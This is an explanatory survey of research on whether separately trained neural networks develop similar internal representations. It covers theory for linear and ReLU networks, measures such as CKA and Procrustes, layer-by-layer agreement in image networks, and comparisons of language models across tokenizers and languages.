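The term with $Q$ contains the information needed for the task. $S$ and $V$ come from the best linear fit to the data, and $Q$ can be any matrix that preserves this information. $P_i$ picks out the irrelevant directions, and $P_u$ picks out the unobserved ones. $\Gamma_2$ is unconstrained, and $\Gamma_1$ is almost unconstrained.

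The restriction on $\Gamma_1$ concerns irrelevant information mixed into the units that carry the answer. The second layer can remove this information only if the hidden layer also holds it separately. For example, the second layer can recover shape perfectly from a hidden layer holding $(x_1 + x_2,\ x_2)$ by subtracting the second unit from the first. It can't recover shape from the single unit $x_1 + x_2$, which is 0 for both the blue circle and the red square.

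The researchers showed how little this restricts the hidden layer using a task in which a network places 16 items in a hierarchy of plants, animals and objects. They found an optimal solution whose hidden activations form a picture of an elephant.

They also let networks wander at random among optimal solutions and used linear regression to predict one network's hidden layer from another's. The scores were only slightly higher on average when the two networks computed the same function. They depended more on whether the hidden layers carried irrelevant information. As a network wandered, its second layer kept adjusting and its output stayed the same, but a separate linear readout fitted to its hidden layer at the start soon stopped working.

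### Why weight noise pins down the representation

Perhaps useful networks have less freedom than this, because they must also cope with noise and with new inputs. Braun and colleagues show that neither requirement narrows the choice of hidden layer. When random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ is added to each input, the expected error rises by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert W_2 W_1\rVert_F^2$$

This again contains only the product of the two matrices. Robustness to input noise and generalization error (the error on data not used in training) can favor one function over another, but they can't distinguish between networks that compute the same function, such as A and B, which give the same output for any picture, including new or noisy ones.

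Noise in the weights is different, because it disturbs each matrix separately. With suitably scaled noise levels, the expected error is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1 X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2\right)$$

where $X$ holds the $P$ inputs as columns. The first part is the total size of the hidden activations, and it appears because any error in a readout weight gets multiplied by the activation of its unit. B's color unit is harmless only while its readout weight is exactly zero. For A the sum in brackets is 4 + 1 = 5, and for B it is 40 + 1 = 41. The lowest possible value is 4, for a layer that holds $x_1/\sqrt{2}$ and a readout that multiplies it by $\sqrt{2}$. That layer has a CKA of 1 with A's.

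In general, all the networks that minimize this sum have the same hidden layer up to a rotation, so CKA between any two of them is 1. Networks that minimize the size of their weights, $\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$, also have the same hidden layer as one another up to a rotation. But a network of the first kind and a network of the second kind usually have hidden layers that differ by more than a rotation, even when they compute the same function, unless the inputs vary equally and independently in all directions.

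### Networks with nonlinear units

Most networks apply a nonlinear step such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. This rules out many changes to the inner layers that would otherwise leave the outputs exactly the same. For example, we usually can't rotate the activations after a ReLU by changing the weights before it. But we can still multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. We can also duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or add units with no outgoing weights.

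Braun and colleagues tried this on ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units, trained to recognize handwritten digits. In one simulation, they reshaped the hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants while keeping the predicted digit for every training image, though the scores behind those predictions may have shifted. In other simulations, they used the exact changes described above, which preserve every output, and could still erase the task's structure from the hidden layer.

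Noise had effects similar to those in linear networks. Weight noise hurt networks with rescaled or added units more than the originals. It hurt networks with duplicated units somewhat less than the originals, because the copies averaged out part of the noise. Input noise did extra damage only when the researchers had altered weights for input directions that never vary in the training images. Without noise, none of the changes raised the error on test images.

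These networks were altered after training, but Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) found in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that ordinary training can also produce very different hidden layers. They trained 1,000 networks, each with two ReLU units, to tell whether two inputs, each +1 or −1, differ. With our pictures, that means answering yes for blue circles and red squares. The 296 networks that learned the task fell into two families, and hidden layers from different families were nearly uncorrelated.

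In the most common type from one family, one unit turns on for the blue circle and the other for the red square, and the readout adds them. In the most common type from the other family, one unit turns on for the red circle and the other for the blue square, and the readout subtracts them from a constant. The CKA between these two hidden layers is 0.2, below the 0.6 expected by chance.

These two types give the same answers on the four training inputs, but they are different functions because at (0, 0), halfway between all four, one answers no and the other yes. Theiss and colleagues added units that leave every output unchanged, to separate representation from function completely. They proved that as a network gets wider, the range of scores its hidden layer can have against any fixed reference grows to a limit that doesn't depend on what the network computes. When the inputs have enough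 dimensions, as images usually do, the limiting range runs from almost perfect correlation to almost perfect anti-correlation.

The proof guarantees this full range only for very wide networks, though narrower ones may have it too. With $P$ inputs, the proof requires up to $P(P-1)/2 - 1$ units beyond the minimum, or up to 499,499 for a thousand images.

### How far equal outputs constrain the last hidden layer

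The last hidden layer can have much less freedom if a network has many possible answers. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider models that score each label by multiplying the last hidden layer's activations with a vector for that label, and then turn the scores into probabilities. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input and label, their last hidden layers $f$ and $f'$ must satisfy

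$$f(x) = A f'(x)$$

for some invertible matrix $A$. The theorem requires layers of equal width, activations that use every dimension of the layer, and label vectors that do too. That takes more labels than hidden units. Language models easily meet this condition, since GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 word pieces and has far fewer units in its last layer. An image classifier with ten categories and hundreds of units can't meet it, and neither can A and B, whose readout ignores the second unit. Even where the theorem applies, $A$ can stretch the layer, so CKA may still be low.

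The guarantee also fails when the probabilities are only nearly equal. The proof uses two models whose activations form one cluster per label. The second model rearranges the clusters, together with their label vectors, so that each label has different neighbors. As the label vectors get longer, both models assign almost no probability to wrong labels, so their outputs barely reflect which labels are neighbors. In one series, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much predicted probabilities differ, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the hidden layers never rose above about 0.001.

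Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in networks trained on CIFAR-10 with only two units in the last hidden layer. In one network, trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another, they lay between automobiles and horses. The average canonical correlation was 0.55, although the two networks performed almost equally well. Their divergence was above 1.1, however, so their outputs were not nearly equal.

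The answer therefore depends on how outputs are compared. A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), compares the raw scores that networks produce before converting them to probabilities. It shows that if two networks' scores agree closely, and the scores vary enough across inputs, their last hidden layers must be nearly linear transformations of each other. In the paper's experiments, student networks trained to match a teacher network's probabilities could predict well and still lose concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher. Students trained to match the teacher's raw scores preserved these concepts better.

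These results support a weak version of the idea that late layers must agree. If two networks have enough labels and assign them exactly equal probabilities, the layer just before the output must also agree. Whether earlier layers must agree is an open problem.

### What similar representations guarantee

The implication in the other direction looks easier, since two layers with the same information should support the same answers. Whether that is true depends on what "support" means. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, measure how much a limited set of predictors, such as all linear ones, can learn about an answer $Y$ from a layer's activations $Z$. They call this usable information:

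$$\text{usable information} = E_{\text{without } Z} - E_{\text{with } Z}$$

Each $E$ is the lowest error any predictor in the set can reach when predicting $Y$, either without the layer's activations or with them. Two layers are functionally similar for a task if neither adds usable information about the answer once we have the other. They are representationally similar if maps in the allowed set can reconstruct each layer from the other.

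Representational similarity then implies functional similarity for every task whose answer is determined by the input. If a map $\psi$ turns the first layer into the second, any readout $h$ that works on the second layer also works on the first, as $h(\psi(Z_1))$. The result assumes that

- each layer is a fixed function of the input, with no randomness
- the reconstruction is perfect in both directions
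- the set of predictors still contains a map after we attach a readout to it.

The reverse doesn't hold, because two layers can share everything relevant to one task and differ in the rest. A's and B's layers are functionally similar for naming shapes but not for naming colors. Linear regression predicts all of the variation in A's layer from B's, but only a tenth of the variation in B's layer from A's.

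The theorem is about what a suitable readout could get from a layer, and it doesn't imply that the two networks' actual outputs are alike. It is therefore consistent with the converse example, in which two networks have identical hidden layers but different outputs. Both layers allow a perfect readout of shape and a perfect readout of color, so they are functionally similar for both tasks. The outputs differ because each network's own readout uses only one of these properties.

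Representational similarity also depends on which maps are allowed as predictors. Allowing more kinds of map can raise the similarity but never lower it. This is why the first layers of the shape-first and color-first networks matched perfectly under linear regression but not under the Procrustes distance, which allows fewer kinds of map.

Almudévar and Ortega tested their theory on 58 image networks and 12,459 pairs of layers. They counted two layers as functionally similar if, after a small trained conversion, each could replace the other and keep more than 95% of the original accuracy. As representational similarity approached 1, the share of pairs that passed also approached 1, but many pairs with low similarity passed too. The same layers were more interchangeable for sorting images into 20 broad groups than into 100 fine categories, so more demanding tasks leave less room for differences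 that don't affect accuracy. The tests didn't include Transformers, and they didn't compare convolutional networks with fully connected ones.

### What is possible and what training produces

The constructed examples prove that networks with equal outputs can have dissimilar hidden layers. They don't show how often trained networks differ, because training doesn't select at random from all the networks that fit the data. Braun and colleagues cite evidence that gradient descent tends to favor certain economical solutions. Their own digit networks, trained from small initial weights, developed hidden layers organized by digit before the researchers rearranged them.

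Training doesn't always settle on one solution. In the experiment by Theiss and colleagues, networks that differed only in their random starting weights split into two families, with 140 of the successful networks in one and 156 in the other. Theiss and colleagues also show that, for a fixed function from either family, choosing the smallest weights leads to a single arrangement of the inputs at any width. This removes needless variation within each family, but the two families still differ.

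The effect of width shows most clearly that networks can learn similar hidden layers even when very different ones are possible. Adding units increases the range of hidden layers that can produce a given function. Yet when Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks at several widths between 16 and 256 units, using 20 seeds per width, the wider networks ended up with more similar outputs and more similar last hidden layers.

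One proposed explanation for such convergence is that harder tasks have fewer solutions. Theiss and colleagues object that larger networks have more ways to implement each solution, so if networks get larger as tasks get harder, the number of possible implementations need not fall. If they are right, task difficulty alone can't explain why large networks come to resemble each other, and part of the explanation must lie in how training selects among the solutions.

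## Do separately trained image networks agree more in early or in late layers?

Separately trained image networks usually agree most in their early layers and less toward the output, which is the opposite of the assumed pattern. In some comparisons, agreement rises slightly again in the last layers, just before the networks have to give the same answers.

### The decline with depth

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to compare ten convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ten trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 categories instead of ten. The early layers of the two groups were similar, but the later layers were not. Untrained networks resembled both groups much less, so the early similarity came from training. The researchers also found that wider networks resembled each other more, with CKA approaching its maximum of 1. Early layers came close to 1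 at smaller widths than later layers did.

The comparison across datasets is a weak test of the assumption, because a network that sorts pictures into ten categories and one that sorts them into 100 don't give the same answers. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) kept the task fixed and changed only the random seed. They trained two copies of each of four convolutional designs (ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19) on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. At each layer they fitted a map from one copy's activations to the other's, then measured how well the mapped activations correlated with the real ones on images left out of the fit. They used three kinds of map: any linear map, rotations and reflections only (Procrustes), and reorderings of the units only.

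Agreement was highest in the earliest layers and fell with depth for all four designs and all three kinds of map. Deep layers still agreed fairly well, scoring above 0.5, except when the map could only reorder units. In that case, the lowest-scoring layer of each design scored between 0.20 and 0.29, and the highest-scoring layer between 0.72 and 0.80. Rotations did almost as well as arbitrary linear maps, so the copies' layers arrange the images in much the same shape, but rotated.

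The decline also appeared on CIFAR-100, between networks of different designs, in a ResNet50 trained without labels, and in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. When the designs differed, layers at similar depths still matched best.

The method may exaggerate the decline in the convolutional networks. To save computation, Kapoor and colleagues used only the activations at the center of the image. These depend on a small patch of the image in an early layer and on most of it in a late layer, so the networks have fewer ways to differ in early layers. The researchers found the same trend at a randomly chosen position, but early-layer activations there also depend on only a small patch.

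In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline with a very different method and a much more varied collection of 162 models. They gave every model 22,248 photographs of objects from 1,854 categories and calculated how similar its activations were for each pair of photographs. They then broke each model's table of similarities into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a score of zero or more. Scores on one dimension might be high for food, and scores on another might be high for round things.

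The researchers paired the dimensions of each model one-to-one with those of every other model. The universality of dimension $k$ in model $m$ is its average match across the other $M-1$ models:

$$\text{universality}(m,k) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m' \neq m} s(m,k;m')$$

Here $s$ is the squared cosine between the two lists of scores, rescaled so that 0 is the level that could easily arise by chance and 1 is a perfect match. The researchers set the chance level by shuffling the photographs, much as Gröger and colleagues did for CKA. The table gives the mean universality at four depths.

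| Relative depth | Mean universality | Correlation of universality with shared meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.377 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.349 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.243 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 (last layer before the output) | 0.196 | 0.61 |

For the last column, people looked at the photographs that scored highest on each dimension and judged whether they shared a meaning, a look, both, or neither. At every depth, raters more often saw a shared meaning in the more universal dimensions, and this link grew stronger toward the output. Raters called only 3% of the early dimensions purely semantic and another 14% a mixture, so the greater agreement in early layers is mostly about how things look.

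Mahner and colleagues caution that they compared each depth with other models' layers at the same depth, so the four averages use different reference sets. Errors in extracting the dimensions can explain only a small part of the low final average, because when they repeated the extraction on the same model's last layer from different starting points, the typical match was 0.84.

Using a third method, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) found in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* that similarity was highest in the early layers, declined gradually, and rose slightly in the final layers in all four pairs of networks. They took images that the networks assigned to one category, cut them into patches, and broke each layer's activations for those patches down into ten concepts, such as a bluejay's tail or the sky behind it. They matched each concept in one network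 to the concept in the other whose strength across the patches correlated with it most closely, then averaged these correlations to measure similarity.

This score is a noisy lower bound. If one network has a single concept for dogs' ears and snouts and the other has a separate concept for each, neither separate concept will match the combined one well, even though both networks have the same information. Part of the decline could therefore come from concepts becoming harder to pair up in deeper layers.

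### What early layers have in common

The usual explanation for early agreement is that photographs share simple features such as edges, corners and contrasts, and early layers can do little except detect them. If so, some of the agreement should be present before training.

Kapoor and colleagues found that networks with random weights agreed less than trained networks, and that the difference was greatest in the deep layers. Training raised the average Procrustes score by 145% in the first half of the network and by 494% in the second half, so late agreement depends more heavily on training. The absolute gains may differ much less than these percentages, because the two halves started from different scores. For example, a rise from 0.30 to 0.74 is about 145% and a rise from 0.10 to 0.59 is about 490%, although the two gains are almost the same size. In the first convolutional layers, training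 changed the agreement little and sometimes lowered it. Those layers compute nearly linear functions of the image even with random weights, so a simple map can match one network's layer to the other's.

The timing of agreement also suggests that networks don't need to master the task before they agree. Kapoor and colleagues compared copies after each of the first ten epochs (passes through the training images). Most of the agreement was there after the first epoch, well before accuracy stopped improving. They found the same when they compared partly trained networks with a fully trained one. They conclude that shared images, network design and early training dynamics drive the agreement more than the final solution to the task does.

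The evidence from the classifiers doesn't fully support this conclusion. One pass through ImageNet includes the label of every training image, so the labels could have shaped the early agreement. The ResNet50 trained without labels is better evidence, because most of its agreement also came in the first epoch. Kapoor and colleagues didn't measure when the agreement arose within that epoch, and they acknowledge that their measures may miss later changes that matter for the task.

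Mahner and colleagues compared the last layer before the output across 79 network designs with random weights. The average universality among these untrained networks was 0.223, slightly above the 0.196 among trained ones. But when the researchers scored the untrained networks against the trained ones, universality was only 0.047, close to the 0.030 for random noise and the 0.031 for raw pixels. The untrained networks evidently resemble one another because they process the same images in broadly similar ways, but they don't share what the trained networks have in common.

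Random networks agreed with each other about as much as trained ones did in this study, but much less in Kapoor and colleagues' study, and it is unclear why. The studies used different measures, and one compared copies of a single design while the other compared many designs. Even so, pixels and random networks scored low when compared with trained networks, which indicates that trained networks' limited agreement in late layers is almost entirely learned.

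Kapoor and colleagues found a similar pattern in brain scans of four people who had looked at the same 1,000 images. Agreement between their responses fell along the visual pathway, from the area that first receives the visual signal to the areas that respond to whole objects. The decline therefore isn't confined to artificial networks, which fits an explanation based on distance from the image.

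### What pulls late layers apart

Late layers differ partly because networks train for different ends. Mahaut and Baroni compared four large models. Two of them, ViT and ConvNeXt, learned to classify labeled images. DINOv2 learned without labels, and iGPT learned to predict an image's next pixel. The researchers used information imbalance, a measure based on nearest neighbors. For each of $N$ images, it takes the nearest neighbor in layer A and finds how that neighbor ranks by closeness in layer B. If $r_i$ is the rank for image $i$, then

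$$\text{imbalance from A to B} \approx \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

The result is near 0 if B keeps A's nearest neighbors and near 1 if the neighbors in B are unrelated to those in A. The result from A to B can differ from the result from B to A, which helps show whether one layer contains more information than the other.

Layers at similar relative depths were generally most alike, but the late layers of DINOv2 were hard to predict from any other model, with an imbalance that was always above 0.4 and reached 0.92. A late layer of DINOv2, however, predicted ViT's layers with an imbalance of at most 0.4. This suggests that DINOv2's late layers retain most of the information in ViT's layers and also contain other information.

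Mahaut and Baroni grouped images by number of edges, color warmth and texture roughness. In the early layers of all four models, more than 48% of an image's ten nearest neighbors were in the same group as the image, compared with about 15% expected by chance. The share fell in the late layers of ViT and ConvNeXt but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT. A classifier can discard color information once it has identified the category, but a model that must predict pixels has to keep it. Every layer of iGPT, including the last, was most similar to the other models' early layers.

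The two classifiers therefore resemble network A in the constructed example, which dropped color at the earliest possible layer, and DINOv2 resembles network B, which passed it on to later layers. But the four models also differ in size, design and training data, so this comparison alone can't isolate the effect of the objective.

Mahner and colleagues made a cleaner comparison of 25 ResNet-50 networks that shared a design and training images but had different tasks. The average universality of a network's dimensions varied by 0.125 across the tasks, and was lowest for removing noise and highest for classifying objects. By contrast, design had no statistically significant effect among 64 ImageNet classifiers, and universality was unrelated to accuracy across the 101 models with known scores. The ranking of tasks depends partly on the comparison group, though. Most of the 162 models learned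 something close to recognizing objects, so a network trained for that is compared with more networks like itself.

Training networks on the same final task doesn't remove the influence of their earlier training. In one comparison, Kondapaneni and colleagues studied DINO and MAE, two transformers first trained without labels by different methods and then trained further on the same bird photographs. DINO's first three layers were similar to MAE's first eight, but similarity dropped sharply in DINO's deeper layers.

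When networks share an objective, a design and a dataset, their remaining differences must come from chance in training, and these can be especially large in oversized networks. For *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained ResNets of many widths and depths. In very wide or very deep ones, they found a "block structure", a long run of mostly later layers whose representations were almost identical to one another. Layers outside the block were often similar across networks, but the block was unique to each one. It also appeared in narrower networks trained on less data, so its appearance depends on a network's size relative to its data.

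In these blocks, a single direction accounts for most of the variation among images, and each layer passes it on to the next. When the researchers removed this direction, the block almost vanished from their similarity maps. A direction that dominant also controls the CKA score. If it accounts for nearly all the variation in layers $X$ and $Y$, then

$$\text{CKA} \approx \langle u_1^X, u_1^Y\rangle^2$$

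where $u_1^X$ and $u_1^Y$ are the two dominant directions. Low CKA between the late layers of two such networks therefore means that these directions differ, while the smaller ones may still match. The researchers could also delete some layers in the block with little loss of accuracy, so differences there don't necessarily matter much to the answer.

### The pull of shared labels

Training on the same labels can also make networks more alike near the output. Kornblith and colleagues compared the last hidden layers of two networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. Each layer had 64 units, but the networks shared only about ten dimensions of variation, the number of categories in the dataset.

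Neural collapse is an extreme form of this tendency. When a classifier goes on training long after it gets every training image right, its last-layer activations for images of the same category tend to bunch around one point. The points for different categories also tend to spread out evenly, so that each is equally far from all the others. Suppose this process is complete in a network with $C$ categories and equally many images in each. After centering, the dot product between the activations for images $i$ and $j$ is

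$$K_{ij} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ have the same label} \\ -\dfrac{a}{C-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Only the overall scale $a$ in this table can vary between networks, and CKA ignores it. Any two fully collapsed networks with the same labels therefore have a CKA of 1 in their last hidden layer, however different their earlier layers are. Ten evenly spaced points span nine dimensions, close to the roughly ten that Kornblith and colleagues observed. This similarity suggests collapse but doesn't establish it, because networks can share directions that separate the categories while images of the same category remain widely scattered.

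Late layers do agree in this way, but their agreement largely reflects the labels. If collapse were complete, two networks would match even if one recognized dogs by their ears and the other by their fur. A high last-layer score would then show that both networks had learned the categories, which we could already tell from their answers.

The dimensions that Mahner and colleagues extracted just before the output show a weaker form of the same tendency. In the most universal tenth of these dimensions, about 78% of the variation in scores was between categories of object, so different photographs of the same kind of thing scored alike. In the least universal tenth, about 71% of the variation was within categories. Raters saw no clear common property in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. So although the late layers agreed less overall, they agreed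 most about what kind of thing a photograph shows.

The theory of neural collapse predicts near-perfect agreement only between classifiers trained with the same labels, and only on the images they trained on. The 162 models had learned from several different sets of labels, from captions or from no labels, and the photographs came from a collection that is not part of common training sets. The comparison therefore didn't test the theory directly, and the low average agreement isn't evidence against it.

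The slight rise that Kondapaneni and colleagues saw is also hard to explain by bunching alone. They compared patches from images of one category at a time, which mostly removes the large differences between categories. Some patches may look like other categories, so a category effect is still possible, but the rise could also mean that networks come to organize details within a category more similarly.

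Separately trained image networks do not agree completely in their late layers. In its last hidden layer, a ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell, which it used to recognize the barbell category. Researchers tried to predict the strength of this concept from the last hidden layer of a small vision transformer with about the same overall accuracy. The prediction was too high for images of weight plates and too low for images of people around gym equipment. The two networks can thus recognize the same category from partly different evidence, and the difference remains just before the output.

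### Why some studies found little similarity in the middle

Kornblith and colleagues note that two earlier studies, from 2017 and 2018, had suggested little similarity between the middle layers of networks trained from different seeds, rather than a gradual decline from a high starting point. The 2017 study introduced SVCCA. The 2018 study, *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, looked for groups of units, one in each network, where every unit in one group was nearly a weighted sum of the units in the other. In the middle layers, the largest such groups were very small.

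Much of the disagreement comes from how the measures treat directions with little variation. Suppose two layers share $s$ directions, each with a variation of 1, and each layer has $r$ further directions, with a variation of $w$, that are unrelated to anything in the other layer. The formulas for CKA and for the average squared correlation in CCA then reduce to

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{s}{s + r w^2}, \qquad \text{CCA} = \frac{s}{s+r}$$

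For a layer with 64 units and ten shared directions, $s$ is 10 and $r$ is 54. If the unrelated directions vary a tenth as much as the shared ones, CKA is 0.95 and CCA is 0.16. Both scores are correct, because the layers share most of their variation but only a small fraction of their directions. Kornblith and colleagues found this pattern in trained networks. The shared directions were mainly the ones with the most variation, and there were far fewer of them than units.

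The search for matching groups of units is stricter still, since a unit with a large unrelated component can fail to qualify even if the rest of its activity is predictable. Kapoor and colleagues got low scores in some layers when they could only reorder units, which is consistent with this account. But individual units in their convolutional networks were not wholly arbitrary. Randomly rotating one copy's units lowered the best layer score in ResNet18 from 0.72 to 0.58 and the worst from 0.20 to 0.15. A random rotation made no difference in the vision transformers, which suggests that separately trained transformers had no preferred set of units in common.

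The choice of measure therefore strongly affects how much two middle layers seem to agree. It has less effect on whether early layers agree more than late ones, since Kapoor and colleagues found the same result for that comparison with strict, intermediate and loose maps.

### Agreement on unfamiliar images

The comparisons above mostly use ordinary photographs. Kapoor and colleagues also tested their ImageNet networks on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, and pictures with inverted colors or added noise. Such a difference between training and test inputs is called a distribution shift. The early layers of two copies agreed about as much on the altered images as on normal ones, while the later layers agreed less. The network trained without labels showed the same pattern.

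Across the 17 sets, two copies agreed more on images they classified more accurately. This link was minimal in the first layer and grew with depth. Accuracy and late agreement might go together because two networks that each classify 90% of the images correctly must give the same answer on at least 80% of them, while two that are each right on only 30% need not agree on any. As long as both networks recognize the images, training on the same labels makes their late layers more alike. When they make mistakes, one may group a sketch of a bear with the dogs and the other with the chairs.

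The correlation doesn't prove that this is the cause. A severe distortion could lower accuracy and disrupt the late layers independently. The network trained without labels also diverged on altered images, although it had no categories to confuse. Still, late layers should agree best when two classifiers have the same labels and the test images resemble their training images. There is much less reason to expect agreement with different labels, different objectives or unfamiliar images.

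Even under the best conditions, separately trained networks do not match completely. Nguyen and colleagues found that wide and deep ResNets with similar overall accuracy on ImageNet made systematically different mistakes. The wide networks did slightly better on scenes and the deep ones on consumer goods.

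## Do separately trained language models agree more in early or in late layers?

When two language models are given the same text, their agreement is often about equally high at every depth, without the steady decline seen in image networks. When each is given the same content in a different language, agreement is usually highest in the middle layers. When one network is given a picture and the other its caption, agreement is highest well past the middle. One large comparison on test questions found that agreement collapsed in the late layers, but its figures are hard to reconcile. Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models released in 2025 or earlier, and the main studies of random seeds use models with less than half a billion parameters.

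### Tokenizers and the first layer

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. The splitting is done by a tokenizer, whose rules differ between developers. One tokenizer may keep "unhappiness" whole while another splits it into "un", "happi" and "ness". Two language models may therefore start from different numbers of tokens for the same text, whereas two image networks start from the same pixels. This makes the input end the most obvious place to look for early layers that differ.

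Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, seem to have found a case where early layers differ and later layers agree. They compared the activations of 14 language models at the last token of each of 800 test questions. CKA similarity between models averaged 0.000 in the embedding layer and 0.944 in the middle layers. They attribute the zero to the models' different vocabularies.

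A score that low is more likely to come from every prompt ending in the same token than from different vocabularies. Prompts usually end that way when a standard chat format surrounds the question. At the last position, the embedding layer contains only that token's embedding, which would be identical for all 800 questions, so centering would leave a table of zeros. In that case, the rise to 0.944 shows only that information about the question reaches the last position in later layers. Different vocabularies can't easily explain the score because a table's participation ratio is never below 1, so by the formula for chance level, even unrelated layers should average at least 1/799, or about 0.001. Some of the models also belong to the same family, and such models normally share a tokenizer.

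Averaging over all the tokens in a sentence avoids this problem. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) did this with small models that had each learned a single language and shared no vocabulary, giving them translations of the same sentences. At every layer, CKA was far higher than for shuffled sentences, and it varied little with depth. Early layers can therefore agree even when the models have separate vocabularies. A sentence's averaged embeddings may already reflect which words it contains, however the tokenizer splits them.

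Tokenizers do affect how early agreement appears. von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, trained 39 models of one design, with a billion parameters each, and varied only the tokenizer and the training languages. In the bilingual models, they compared sentences with their translations inside a single network. At each layer they counted how often a sentence and its true translation were closer to each other than to any other candidate:

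$$\mu(\ell) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\!\left[S_{ii} > \max_{j\neq i}\{S_{ij},\, S_{ji}\}\right]$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the similarity at layer $\ell$ between sentence $i$ in one language and sentence $j$ in the other, and the bracket equals 1 when its condition holds.

Agreement scores in layers 0 to 8 were much lower with a tokenizer that spread its 64,000 tokens over 419 languages than with one built for five languages. In layers 9 to 15, scores were high with both, apart from a drop at the final layer. For English and German, scores first reached 0.90 at layer 13 with the 419-language tokenizer and at layer 10 with one made for those two languages. The 419-language tokenizer delayed agreement but did not prevent it. Training on a second language helped or hurt the first by about the same amount with every tokenizer, so the earlier agreement had little practical effect.

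The tokenizer also matters at the output end of the network, because the output stage gives one score to each token in the model's vocabulary. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fitted linear maps from one model's last hidden layer to another's, then generated text with the second model's output stage. Across 23 pairs of models with at least four billion parameters, text quality correlated at 0.90 with how often the two tokenizers split the same text into matching tokens. All the pairs that produced good text matched on at least 67% of tokens, and all the pairs that failed matched on 24% or less.

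Gorbett and Jana then repeated the mapping at several depths, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on 100 multiple-choice questions. Maps at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the networks gave 0% accuracy in both directions. At the last layer, mapping from Qwen to Llama gave 70% accuracy, the same as Qwen's own score, and mapping from Llama to Qwen gave 58%, the same as Llama's. They conclude that linear compatibility between models exists only in the last layer or two.

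The test can't support that conclusion, because it sends mapped middle-layer activations to the output stage without running the layers in between. Even a perfect map would produce only the second model's middle-layer activations, which its output stage was not trained to decode. Armstrong and colleagues fitted linear maps at a relative depth of 0.75 and could transfer readouts made for that depth, so useful linear correspondences exist before the last layers.

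### The same text in two models

The broadest layer-by-layer comparison found about as much agreement between models in early layers as in late ones. Wolfram and Schein computed nearest-neighbor overlap for every pair of layers in every pair of 24 open models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. In all the model pairs, layers at similar relative depths overlapped more than other layers did. When they took each layer's best match in the other model, the overlap was about as high for early and late layers as for middle ones. Wu, Belinkov and colleagues found in 2020 that early layers were more alike than late ones, but they studied older models, such as BERT.

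Equal scores at different depths don't necessarily mean that the models agree about the same things. In the earlier example of layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, many of the shared neighbors ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, so the match may have depended almost entirely on the closing words. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six neighbors for the same text, but none of Llama's ten neighbors at layer 30 were among its neighbors at layer 10. Wolfram and Schein found no obvious surface feature linking the later set.

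Relative depth is a poorer guide to which layers match when one model has many more layers than the other. Wolfram and Schein compared the 80 layers of Llama-3.1-70B with the 32 layers of Mistral-7B. The early layers corresponded almost one to one, while a long stretch of Llama's middle layers matched a much shorter stretch of Mistral's. The late layers all resembled one another, so it was harder to tell which matched which.

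Other pairs of models show different patterns across layers. Herbst and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B, which generates text, with NV-Embed-v2, which turns whole texts into lists of numbers for search. The models' neighbor overlap was about 0.5 across many early and middle layers, but the final layers didn't reach the maximum. The models' different tasks could explain the difference near the output. Zhou and colleagues compared two small English models from different developers and found that CKA was higher at both ends than in the middle. Bali and colleagues matched attention heads across seeds and also found the least agreement in the middle.

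Late layers can differ even when two models start from the same weights. Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma-2-9B with a version that Google had further trained to follow instructions. The two models matched well at all depths on ordinary web text, but their late layers were much less alike on prompts that contained instructions. Late-layer agreement can therefore depend on whether the inputs call for the behavior that the extra training changed.

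### The same sentence in two languages

Translations let researchers change the form of an input while keeping most of its meaning. Wolfram and Schein gave one model English passages from books and another model their German translations. Neighbor overlap between the models was lower than when both read the same language, and it was highest between middle layers.

Zhou and colleagues ran a stricter test on the Goldfish models, which have 125 million parameters, share a design and were each trained on one language. Across 36 language pairs, last-layer CKA averaged 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 for shuffled ones. Related languages scored higher than unrelated ones, with 0.82 for English and German but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. The scores also depended heavily on how the researchers summarized a sentence. When they compared individual words with their translations, the average fell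 to 0.38 and the chance level to 0.03. Five models with about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, each for a different language, averaged 0.71 in the last layer, against 0.18 for shuffled sentences.

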